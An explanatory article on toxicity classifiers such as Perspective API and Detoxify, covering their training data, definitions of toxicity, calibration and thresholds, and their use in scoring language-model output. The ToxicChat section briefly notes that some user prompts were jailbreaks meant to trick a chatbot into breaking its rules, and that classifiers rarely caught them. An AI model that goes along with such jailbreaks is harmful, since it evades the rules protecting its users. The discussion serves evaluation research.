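# Toxicity classifiers built for social-media moderation as scorers of language-model output

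## Toxicity classifiers and how they came to score language models

A toxicity classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to find the text toxic. Toxic means, roughly, rude or hostile enough to drive others out of a conversation. News sites, forums and social networks use these classifiers to sort readers' comments; a high score might send a comment to a human moderator or prompt its writer to reconsider it. The best known is Perspective API, or Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and offers free of charge.

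Since about 2020, researchers and AI companies have also used these classifiers to grade text written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To check whether a new model is less abusive than the old one, a company generates thousands of passages with each, runs them through a toxicity classifier and compares the shares that score high. Jigsaw did not design Perspective for this, and most of what researchers know about the errors of such classifiers comes from tests on comments that people wrote.

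### How a classifier learns from comments

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives an unusually full account of how to build such a classifier. Theirs detects personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity, but the method is the same. The researchers, who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, started from 63 million comments on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. Only about 1% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few for a model to learn from, so they added comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of the block. About 17% of these were attacks. The random sample and the added comments together came to 115,737 comments.

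At least ten crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, then judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.45, which is typical for this kind of work. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

When raters disagree, the builder of a classifier has to choose what it should learn to predict. If seven of ten raters call a comment an attack, the builder can label it an attack by majority vote or use the fraction, 0.7, as the target. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and models trained on the fractions did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict. The score from such a model predicts the share of raters who would object to the text. Their model's only input was which short runs of characters occurred in the comment, with nothing about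 the author or the surrounding conversation. It still predicted the pooled verdict of ten raters better than a panel of three other raters did. But it was trained to predict how a particular group of raters reacted to Wikipedia comments, and its accuracy was measured only on that task.

### Perspective and the open alternatives

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) traces Perspective back to this same collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020), the version in use in 2020 was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen et al., 2022) describes its successor, which was trained in two stages. It first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, with half the material from a general web corpus and half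 from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then learned to predict human toxicity labels on 38 million records, most of them in English, which Jigsaw took from the texts customers sent to Perspective. Some generated text may have been among them, since researchers were sending it to Perspective by then, but most of the traffic came from comment moderation.

Besides toxicity, Perspective scores attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages. Publishers adopted it on a large scale. VentureBeat reported 500 million requests a day in 2021 (*Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*), and Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* puts usage at almost two billion calls a day from more than 1,000 partners.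 According to Jigsaw, the New York Times was able to open three times as many articles to comments.

Perspective runs only on Google's servers, and outsiders cannot inspect the model. Several open classifiers, which anyone can download, do the same work.

Detoxify is a set of three models from the company Unitary. According to the model card for one of them, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary trained each on data from a public competition that Jigsaw ran between 2018 and 2020. One model used Wikipedia comments, another used comments from the Civil Comments collection, and the third used both. Up to ten raters had marked each comment on a scale from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic". Detoxify is therefore closely related to Perspective, since it relies on Jigsaw's data and idea of toxicity.

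In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built a hate-speech classifier from RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model. They first trained it on 11 earlier datasets containing about 469,000 entries. Trained annotators then wrote new entries meant to fool it, the researchers retrained it on those entries, and the annotators tried again. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The classifier also has a narrower target than Perspective, covering only abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as religion or gender, so it excludes a simple insult between strangers.

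A language model wrote the training text for the ToxiGen classifiers. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half were meant to be toxic, and nearly all were free of swearwords and slurs. They then used the statements to retrain two existing classifiers, one of them a version of RoBERTa. Most statements had no human label and counted as toxic if the prompt that produced them consisted of toxic examples. People rated the output of 125 prompts. For statements generated at GPT-3's ordinary settings, they agreed with 95% of the harmless labels but only 68% of the toxic ones. A classifier trained on such labels learns partly to recognise the kind of prompt behind a statement, which is not quite the same as recognising what people find toxic.

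### From a score to an error rate

To count toxic texts, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic, and every threshold produces two kinds of mistakes. The table shows how an imaginary classifier would sort 1,000 comments. Of these comments, 8% are toxic, the same share that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, found among 1.8 million comments from online forums. The other figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

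| | Raters judge toxic | Raters judge not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (flagged) | 60 | 46 | 106 |
| Score at or below the threshold | 20 | 874 | 894 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that raters judge toxic, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. The true-positive rate is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags, here 46 of 920, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that raters also judge toxic, here 60 of 106, or 57%. Precision is only 57% despite the low false-positive rate because non-toxic texts far outnumber toxic ones. A higher threshold would flag fewer texts in both columns, which would reduce false positives but miss more toxic texts.

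Precision also depends on how much of the collection is toxic. Suppose the same classifier, with the same two rates, is run on 1,000 texts of which only ten are toxic. It will flag seven or eight of those and about 50 harmless ones, and precision falls to 13%. The flagged share, nearly 6%, is almost six times the true share, so anyone who reports it as a model's toxicity will overstate the problem by that much.

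Wulczyn and colleagues set the threshold of their Wikipedia classifier at 0.425, where the true-positive rate was 63%, the false-positive rate 0.34% and precision 63%. They chose that threshold because false positives and false negatives are equal in number there, so the share of comments flagged equals the share that raters call attacks, even though more than a third of the flagged comments are not attacks. The errors balance only when about 1% of comments are attacks, the prevalence for which they tuned the threshold.

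### Why researchers borrowed them

Researchers turned to toxicity classifiers mainly because language models produced too much text for people to rate. Gehman and colleagues, whose set of 100,000 sentence openings became a standard test of language models, collected 25 continuations of each opening from each model, or about 2.5 million texts per model. Having ten people rate each text would have required 25 million judgements per model. They also scored at least 80 gigabytes of web text, and they say that human annotation at that scale was not feasible.

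Perspective was an attractive tool for scoring language-model output. Hartmann and colleagues note that it was free, responded in about 100 milliseconds, offered higher quotas on request, and gave a single number for any short text without preparation. Jigsaw also published more about its model than most commercial providers do. Perspective performed better than academic hate-speech models on real-world data, though still poorly in absolute terms.

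After that, a laboratory that wanted to compare its model with earlier ones had to score it with the same tool. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on its language model GLaM, followed previous studies in using Perspective. The tool, which was built for social-media moderation, does not accept empty text, so the researchers entered a score of 0 by hand when the model produced nothing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of 30 models, also used Perspective but repeated its developers' extensive caveats about the scores' validity. By the time of *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Perspective-scored prompts were a common benchmark for both commercial models and new methods of making models less toxic.

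Jigsaw welcomed the use of Perspective to test language models. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, recalled in an interview for Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that the team had been thinking about "people talking to each other" when it built Perspective. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had since used it to test their models, and Vasserman called this the standard technique.

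The open classifiers spread in much the same way, as defaults in software packages. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists the RoBERTa hate-speech classifier as the default, with a threshold of 0.5. The card takes that threshold from Gehman and colleagues, who had used it on Perspective's scores, so a cut-off chosen for one classifier is now applied to another that detects something different. Amazon's evaluation service scores generated text with Detoxify unless the user picks the ToxiGen classifier. Amazon Web Services' *Toxicity* warns that the scores "may be biased or unreliable".

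### How widely, and until when

Only one of the works discussed here, by Hartmann and colleagues, counts this uptake systematically. They searched three bibliographic databases, read what they could retrieve and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

Perspective is a baseline in 83 of the papers, which compare its performance with that of other systems. Another 140 use it as a tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discourse, and 29 to filter training data for language models. The remaining 18 critique Perspective itself. In total, 90 of the 241 papers use Perspective to build or evaluate language models.

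The total is probably an undercount. The main search missed 12 of the 241 papers, which turned up only through citations, and company reports that never reach an academic database are easy to miss. The split between uses is less certain than the total. One author assigned the categories by hand, and a language model then labelled the papers again as a check. Its labels matched the author's in 97% of cases on whether a paper used Perspective at all, but in only 80% on the type of use. The author reviewed the disagreements and changed three labels.

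Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that the company would consider requests for access only until February 2026, so there have been no new users since. Jigsaw's explanation is that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others will be able to study the old scores. But from January 2027 nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's output or to check a published figure by rerunning the texts. Evaluators will have to rely on the open classifiers, or on newer tools that are themselves language models.

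The published figures will stay in use, and they rest on the assumption that a classifier makes about the same errors on generated text as on comments. An early check by Gehman and colleagues, reported in a footnote to a paper on another subject, hinted that it might not. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 passages generated by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Their judgements matched Perspective's 88% of the time on the web documents and 80% of the time on the GPT-2 passages, and the correlation with its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. With samples this small, the eight-point gap could be chance. The drop in correlation is less likely to be chance, but a correlation also shrinks when a sample contains a narrower range of toxicity, and the two samples may well have differed in that.

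## What "toxic" means for a comment and for a model's output

To count a classifier's errors on generated text, we need to know which texts it should flag. Jigsaw settled this for comments in Perspective API's *How it Works*, which defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the discussion.

The definition assumes that somebody wrote the comment and can be blamed for its rudeness, that other people are reading it, and that all of them are in a discussion they can leave. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research project behind the models, accordingly describes Perspective as scoring a comment's potential impact on a conversation. These assumptions hold on a news site, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who asked for it, and a short story or translation written on request is not a turn in a discussion.

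Ordinary people do not seem to judge toxicity by whether a comment would drive readers away either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic, and none of the themes they drew from the answers was about driving people away. Of the 79 people who gave usable answers, about 60% mentioned insulting or demeaning language, a third mentioned attacks on identity, 19% mentioned profanity and 16% mentioned threats. About one in ten mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive.

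The same researchers then had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters for each comment. Raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. That figure overstates disagreement over ordinary comments because the researchers chose more comments from the score ranges where a pilot had found people divided. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+. Whether a text is toxic therefore depends partly on who reads it, and someone testing a language model often does not know who that will be.

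### One definition for users, another for raters

Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for the people who labelled Perspective's training data accept either condition alone. In the DeepMind study *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reused those instructions with slight changes, defining text as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

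If two friends swear at each other in a thread and nobody minds, their comments are not toxic under Jigsaw's published definition, because nobody is likely to leave. A rater following the instructions can still mark them as toxic for the swearing alone. The instructions' looser wording also lets people rate a poem or a page of dialogue without imagining a discussion around it. But a classifier trained on such labels learns to recognise text that people find rude, which is only part of Jigsaw's definition.

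The other part, that toxic comments make people leave, is a claim about behaviour, and the evidence for it is mixed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid from a randomly chosen group every post, comment and reply on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that Detoxify scored above 0.3, about 7% of what they would have seen. This group spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook, a fall of 9%, when they should have spent more if toxicity drove people away. A combined measure of their engagement across the three platforms also fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations, while their time on other, related sites rose by 22%. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments underneath.

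But someone can read a quarrel for an hour and decide never to post there, so time on a platform does not quite measure what the definition describes. The extension also hid content in people's feeds, and presumably little of it was aimed at them personally. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* suggests the opposite effect on people who are targeted, although an association does not prove that the comments were the cause. Toxicity may well drive out the people it is aimed at while holding the attention of onlookers. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw's definition treats a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text. A chatbot's user is in the position of the Wikipedia editors only when the model insults that user.

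### Outputs that have no counterpart in a comment thread

Language models write many things that people rarely post as comments. For five of these, the table compares what a toxicity classifier is built to measure with what someone checking a model's safety would want to know.

| Output | What the classifier is built to report | What a safety evaluator wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of a slur that the user asked about | Whether the passage, slur included, reads as rude or hateful | Whether the explanation is accurate and does not turn the word against anyone |
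| A villain's speech in a story | Whether the speech reads as insulting or threatening, as it probably should | Whether the user wanted fiction or a pretext for abusing real people |
| A translation of an insult | Whether the translated words are insulting | Whether the translation is faithful, since a softened one would be a mistake |
| A courteous answer that gives dangerous help | Whether the answer is rude, which it is not | Whether a reader could use it to hurt someone |
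| A polite stereotype | Whether people would find the remark disrespectful, on which they may differ | Whether the model demeans the group, in this answer or as a pattern across many |

The explanation, the speech and the translation all contain hostile words that the model is not directing at anybody. Perspective receives the words without the request that led to them, so it has little context for scoring them. Human raters had similar trouble in the study by Welbl and colleagues. They were unsure whether quoting toxic text counts as toxic, even when the writer quotes it to disagree, and whether satire, neutral reports of war and crime, and rudeness towards Nazis do. The preceding conversation or the author's reputation may settle the question for a comment, but generated text may have neither.

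Welbl and colleagues removed some of the ambiguity by showing raters the prompt and asking them to judge the continuation in that context. One of their examples begins "Poor people don't deserve to live". Raters should mark the continuation as toxic if the model adds "in nice houses", but not if it adds "in squalor". Neither ending is toxic by itself, so an evaluator who gives a classifier only the continuation loses this distinction.

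A courteous but dangerous answer raises a different problem, because a classifier is right to give it a low toxicity score. Welbl and colleagues mention false medical information and disinformation that misleads voters as harms outside the usual definitions of toxicity. *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) of how researchers evaluate the safety of language models, lists toxicity alongside bias, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation. Yet its description of toxicity is broader than Jigsaw's, since it includes "harmful content" generally and incitement to violence. Two papers that both report a model's toxicity may therefore be measuring different things.

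It is harder to decide whether a politely worded stereotype is toxic. The rater instructions from Welbl and colleagues list stereotypes under identity-based negativity, so a rater might well mark one as toxic despite the polite wording. A low score would then be the classifier's mistake. But some biases appear only across many outputs, such as when a model nearly always makes the doctor in a story a man. No single story is toxic, so a classifier that scores one text at a time cannot detect the pattern.

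### Misjudging toxicity and measuring the wrong thing

A toxicity classifier can mislead an evaluator by misjudging toxicity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. A classifier can also mislead by judging toxicity correctly when the evaluator needs to know something else, as when it gives a low score to polite instructions for making a poison. Better training data might fix the first problem but not the second, because even a perfect toxicity classifier would give those instructions a low score.

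Few studies collect the human ratings needed to tell whether a classifier has misjudged toxicity or toxicity was the wrong thing to measure. People would have to rate the same texts twice, once for toxicity under Jigsaw's instructions and once for whatever the evaluator cares about. Disagreement between the classifier's scores and the toxicity ratings would show the first problem, and disagreement between the two sets of human ratings would show the second.

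Research on politicians comes closest to measuring the second fault. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) reasoned from Jigsaw's definition that a toxicity classifier should detect markers of political incivility. It therefore counted posts by US legislators as uncivil if Detoxify scored them above 0.82, a threshold chosen with the help of manual annotation. In *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), Gervais, Dye and Chin tested the same assumption for Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the study compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human coding of political incivility, and the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

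F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate into one figure between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate ÷ (precision + true-positive rate)

Perspective would get 0.33 if, for example, a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil and it caught a third of all the uncivil ones. A poorly chosen cut-off cannot explain the score, because 0.33 is the best result over all thresholds. But F1 depends on prevalence, and if a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would also give 0.33. Perspective may also have misjudged the toxicity of some tweets, which cannot be ruled out without toxicity ratings for the same tweets. Still, a politician can call an opponent's election illegitimate in measured language, and a classifier built to detect rudeness would not be expected to flag that.

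*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found much the same with spoken language. The researchers collected human judgements of civility for a month of three American news programmes. People perceived significant differences between the programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably reflect them. The scores were mostly noise in the range that people judged civil or borderline. This is discouraging for anyone using them to compare two chatbots, since most of what chatbots write is civil.

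Evaluators can also define the concept they want to measure in the scorer's instructions. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, a guide for scoring tweets from 0 to 3. Criticism of a policy or party scores 0 if it contains no insults, contempt or attacks on the opponent's legitimacy. If a politician quotes uncivil language in order to condemn it, the model should score the politician's own stance and disregard the quoted words. An evaluator could use a similar rule for output that explains a slur.

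### Whether a model may use a reclaimed slur

Members of a group targeted by a slur sometimes reclaim the word and use it among themselves without hostility. Hartmann and colleagues count it as over-moderation when Perspective flags comments containing these reclaimed slurs. Flagging such words is less clearly a mistake in generated text.

Welbl and colleagues think that group members can use a reclaimed slur safely, but that generated text cannot safely include one because a language model has no identity. They made this argument in response to a weakness they acknowledged in their instructions, which did not prompt raters to consider a writer's race or dialect. They also conceded that their approach would be wrong for some applications.

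In fiction and dialect writing, the words belong to a character or to the user, so the model's lack of identity does not settle whether they are acceptable. A novelist who asks for a conversation between two drag queens wants them to talk the way drag queens talk, and someone who writes in African-American English may want a letter edited without having its vocabulary cleaned up. Hartmann and colleagues add that developers who use Perspective to filter training data remove a disproportionate amount of these communities' speech, which leaves models worse at producing it. Welbl and colleagues share some of this concern and treat the ability to model text by people from different groups, in different dialects, as necessary for fairness.

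The argument from identity is strongest for a chatbot that speaks for itself. It is weaker for the texts that Welbl and colleagues had rated, because most of these were continuations of sentences from the web, in which the model keeps the human writer's voice. An evaluator who applies their rule to every output will count each flagged reclaimed slur as a correct detection. An evaluator who makes an exception for fiction will count some of them as false positives, so the two will report different error rates for the same classifier on the same texts.

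### An early test on chatbot conversations

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to test comment-trained classifiers on real exchanges between people and a chatbot. It used 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, using a definition of undesired content from earlier research. About 7% of the prompts were toxic. The researchers ran existing classifiers on half of the data and trained RoBERTa separately on several datasets to see which gave the best results.

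| Classifier | Precision | True-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 91% | 3% | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84% | 12% | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57% | 19% | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa trained on abuse directed at chatbots | 60% | 47% | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 76% | 69% | 0.72 |

Nearly every prompt that Perspective flagged was toxic, but it missed 97% of the toxic ones. Some of the toxic prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules and can look harmless. Perspective caught 1% of these. But jailbreaks made up only about a quarter of the toxic prompts, so they cannot account for most of the misses.

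The threshold accounts for more of the missed toxic prompts. Lin and colleagues had used Perspective to filter the data before labelling it, treating any prompt that scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial sample, this filter lost only one of 48 toxic prompts, so most toxic prompts must have scored between 0.04 and 0.7. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but the researchers found no threshold that separated toxic from harmless prompts well.

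The RoBERTa results are more informative about the training data because the model stayed the same throughout. Its F1 was 0.28 when trained on Jigsaw's comments and 0.72 when trained on ToxicChat's own prompts. Part of that gap must come from the way people write to chatbots, in questions and instructions, and part from labellers using a different definition of toxicity. The experiment cannot show how much of the failure was misjudged toxicity and how much was a mismatch of definitions.

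ToxicChat also concerns only what users wrote. The researchers trained one version on Vicuna's replies, which reached 0.63, but it still had to predict whether the user's prompt was toxic. ToxicChat is good evidence against relying on Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 to screen requests to a chatbot, but it gives no error rate for the chatbot's answers.

Later work has extended the tests to advice and made the definition of toxicity adjustable. Liu and colleagues describe LifeTox, a dataset about everyday life advice in which the harm is hidden by euphemism or sarcasm, or can be recognized only with knowledge of how the world works. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are themselves language models, take a written policy along with the text, so an evaluator can test for dangerous help directly instead of hoping that a toxicity score will reflect it. As Hartmann and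 colleagues observe, whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition, and researchers track changes to such prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to models.

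## What a toxicity score means and how thresholds are chosen

Jigsaw intends Perspective's score as the probability that someone will perceive a text as toxic, according to the Perspective API home page. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, says that if "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a software vendor's copy of notes from Jigsaw's documentation, each training label was the share of a comment's three to ten raters who tagged it as toxic.

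A toxicity score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. As Welbl and colleagues point out, a text that scores 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one that scores 0.5. A mild insult that everyone recognises can outscore a death threat that half its readers would miss. The manual for a data-filtering tool from OpenDCAI nevertheless describes scores as levels of toxicity, with those below 0.3 as low or none, those from 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything higher as high. Averages are easy to misread for the same reason. If the comments on a page average 0.2, one in five may be a plain insult, or all of them may be remarks that a few people would mind.

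A score near 0.5 is ambiguous even when read as a probability. Readers may be evenly divided over the text, or the classifier may be uncertain, for instance because the slang is unfamiliar. Jigsaw's example of eight people in ten suggests the first reading. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw suggested the second when she told VentureBeat that mid-range scores indicate low confidence. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to report how much people agree instead of how confident the model is. They also mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words, so the score of a longer text describes only its opening. Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention this limit.

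### Calibration depends on the collection

Human ratings can be used to check whether such scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Researchers seem to disagree about whether Perspective's scores are. Welbl and colleagues say so, but Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated because Jigsaw, according to its documentation, normalised them against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Toxic texts are much rarer in real comment sections, making up only 8% of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues studied.

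The two descriptions are compatible because scores are calibrated only for a particular collection. Suppose a balanced collection contains 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless texts, and 100 of the 2,000 score about 0.7. If the scores are calibrated there, 70 of those 100 are toxic and 30 are harmless. A forum with 1,000 toxic texts and 49,000 harmless ones would have 49 times as many harmless texts at that score, or 1,470, but still only 70 toxic ones. With the same classifier, only 4.5% of the forum's 1,540 texts at that score would be toxic.

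Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, measured how far off Perspective's scores were on real comments. They collected comments about the same news stories from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Crowd workers labelled about 1,150 comments from each platform using Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity. Five workers judged each comment, and the majority vote set its label. Wu and Resnick then fitted a calibration curve for each platform, which estimates the share of comments that are toxic at each score.

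On all three platforms, the toxic share was lower than the score. For example, fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic, as one would expect if Jigsaw had normalised the scores to a balanced collection. The toxic share at a given score also differed between platforms. At 0.5, a YouTube comment was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment.

Wu and Resnick used the curves to estimate that 12.9% of comments on news on YouTube were toxic in 2022, compared with 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. When they averaged Perspective's scores as if they were probabilities, the estimates were far too high on every platform.

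### Correcting a score for prevalence

The arithmetic of the forum example works for any score and any prevalence. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a text is toxic divided by the probability that it is not:

odds that the text is toxic = s ÷ (1 − s) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here s is a score calibrated on a balanced collection, and p is the prevalence in the new collection. A score of 0.7 has odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. If 2% of the new texts are toxic, the second factor is 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.02, and the adjusted odds are 0.048. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 4.5%, as before. The table applies the same formula to other scores.

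| Score | Half the texts are toxic | 8% are toxic | 2% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 26% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 62% | 28% |

By this formula, a text is as likely to be toxic as not when its score equals 1 − p, which is 0.92 if 8% of texts are toxic and 0.98 if 2% are. Probabilities from the formula apply to texts with exactly the given score. The toxic share of all texts above a threshold is larger than the share at the threshold, because some of them score much higher.

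The correction assumes that the two collections differ only in their proportion of toxic texts, and that toxic and harmless texts each have the same spread of scores in both. In the forum example, 3% of the harmless texts scored about 0.7 in both collections. On a forum where friends swear at each other, more of the harmless texts would score that high, and even the corrected probability would be too high.

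Wu and Resnick compare this with a rival assumption, that the calibration curve stays fixed, so a score of 0.7 means the same probability in every collection and needs no correction for prevalence. They suggest choosing between the two by considering the direction of causation. A disease causes its symptoms, so patients should show much the same symptoms whether the disease is rare or common, which fits the first assumption. With toxicity, it is more natural to say that a comment's words cause readers to judge it toxic. The same words should then get the same verdict anywhere, which favors a fixed curve. The curve may still vary, however, because different kinds of comments can get the same score. If friendly swearing and veiled insults both score 0.6, the probability that a comment with that score is toxic depends on which kind is more common in the forum.

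Choosing the wrong assumption can produce large errors, as the researchers showed with simulated data. In one simulation, the score distributions were fixed, and the share of positive items rose from 20% in one collection to 60% in the next. Wrongly assuming a fixed curve gave an estimate of 53% for the new share when the classifier separated positive from negative items well, but 24% when it separated them poorly. In another simulation, the curve was fixed and the true share was 33%. Wrongly assuming fixed score distributions gave an estimate of 98% with the poor classifier.

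An unannounced change to Perspective in May 2022 provided a test on real comments. Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores, although the comments had presumably not become less toxic so suddenly. Wu and Resnick fitted separate curves for the old and new versions. The estimates that assumed a fixed curve then changed only slightly, while those that assumed fixed score distributions fell sharply. So the curve seems to have been stable from month to month within one platform. It differed across platforms, but at least in the direction expected from the odds correction, since YouTube had both the highest curve and the most toxic comments.

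The odds correction explains why a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance that the text is toxic, and roughly how large the gap can be. It cannot replace human labels for some of the texts being scored, which Wu and Resnick consider necessary for any estimate of prevalence.

### Which thresholds people use

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) reports that social-media researchers usually set the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. It also describes a study of YouTube comments after Islamist attacks that counted a comment as an ethnic insult only if Perspective's identity-attack score exceeded 0.9. Nogara and colleagues themselves found that Perspective scores German text higher than text in other languages, so a single threshold is stricter for German speakers.

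Moderators tend to set higher thresholds. Jigsaw told VentureBeat in 2021 that most Perspective users, including the New York Times, chose thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. Talk, a comment system for news sites described in the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, has a default threshold of 0.8. Someone whose comment scores above that gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator. A false positive in Talk annoys the writer and takes up some of their time, while a study that counts toxic comments includes the error in its result.

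Jigsaw's guidance on thresholds, as ModsysML reproduces it, varies with the purpose. A site with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or more, while a site with many might focus on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. Jigsaw advises social scientists who study harassment to experiment with 0.7 or 0.9, and researchers who filter toxic text out of a dataset to use 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. Welbl and colleagues used much lower thresholds to test how filtering affects a language model. They removed web documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and at the strictest setting only 22% of the documents remained.

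These recommendations reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. They don't include an estimate of how many mistakes to expect at 0.7 on a particular set of tweets, so researchers have to find that out by experimenting. People also apply these thresholds to other classifiers. When a GitHub user asked which threshold to use with Detoxify and mentioned Jigsaw's 0.7 for social scientists, the reply was that 0.7 sounded like a good starting point, but that the choice would depend on the use and on the tolerance for each kind of error.

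Hartmann and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as arbitrary and often unreported, a general judgement for which they give no figures. They acknowledge that some researchers tested their thresholds, citing two studies of American politics.

### Testing a threshold on tweets to politicians

Both studies draw on tweets to and about candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2018. The first, *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections* (Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman, 2020), aimed to find adversarial tweets, meaning those intended to hurt, embarrass or humiliate someone. The researchers took ten tweets from each tenth of Perspective's scale, and annotators judged 44 of the 100 adversarial. A threshold of 0.7 gave a precision of 90%, since 27 of the 30 tweets above it were adversarial, and a true-positive rate of 61%, since the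 other 17 adversarial tweets were among the 70 below it.

Finding 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 74% to 98%, but the result held up in seven more samples of 100 that the researchers drew from the tweets Perspective had flagged. Annotators found between 92 and 97 adversarial tweets in each sample.

The true-positive rate is much less certain, because the sample has equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring tweets and the real data do not. In the second study, *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates*, Hua, Naaman and Ristenpart (2020) scored 1.2 million replies to the candidates, and only 14% had scores above 0.7. Suppose 90% of those were adversarial. If 10% of the remaining replies were also adversarial, Perspective would have caught 59% of all adversarial replies. If 24% of the remaining replies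 were adversarial, as in the sample of 100, it would have caught only 38%.

The second study also shows how strongly the flagged share depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies flagged | 28% | 21% | 14% | 9% | 4% |

Between 4% and 28% of replies to candidates counted as adversarial, depending on the threshold. Comparisons between users depended less on the threshold. At every threshold, a small group of users wrote a large part of the adversarial replies (at 0.7, a fifth of the users wrote 49%), and people who rarely replied contributed more than their share.

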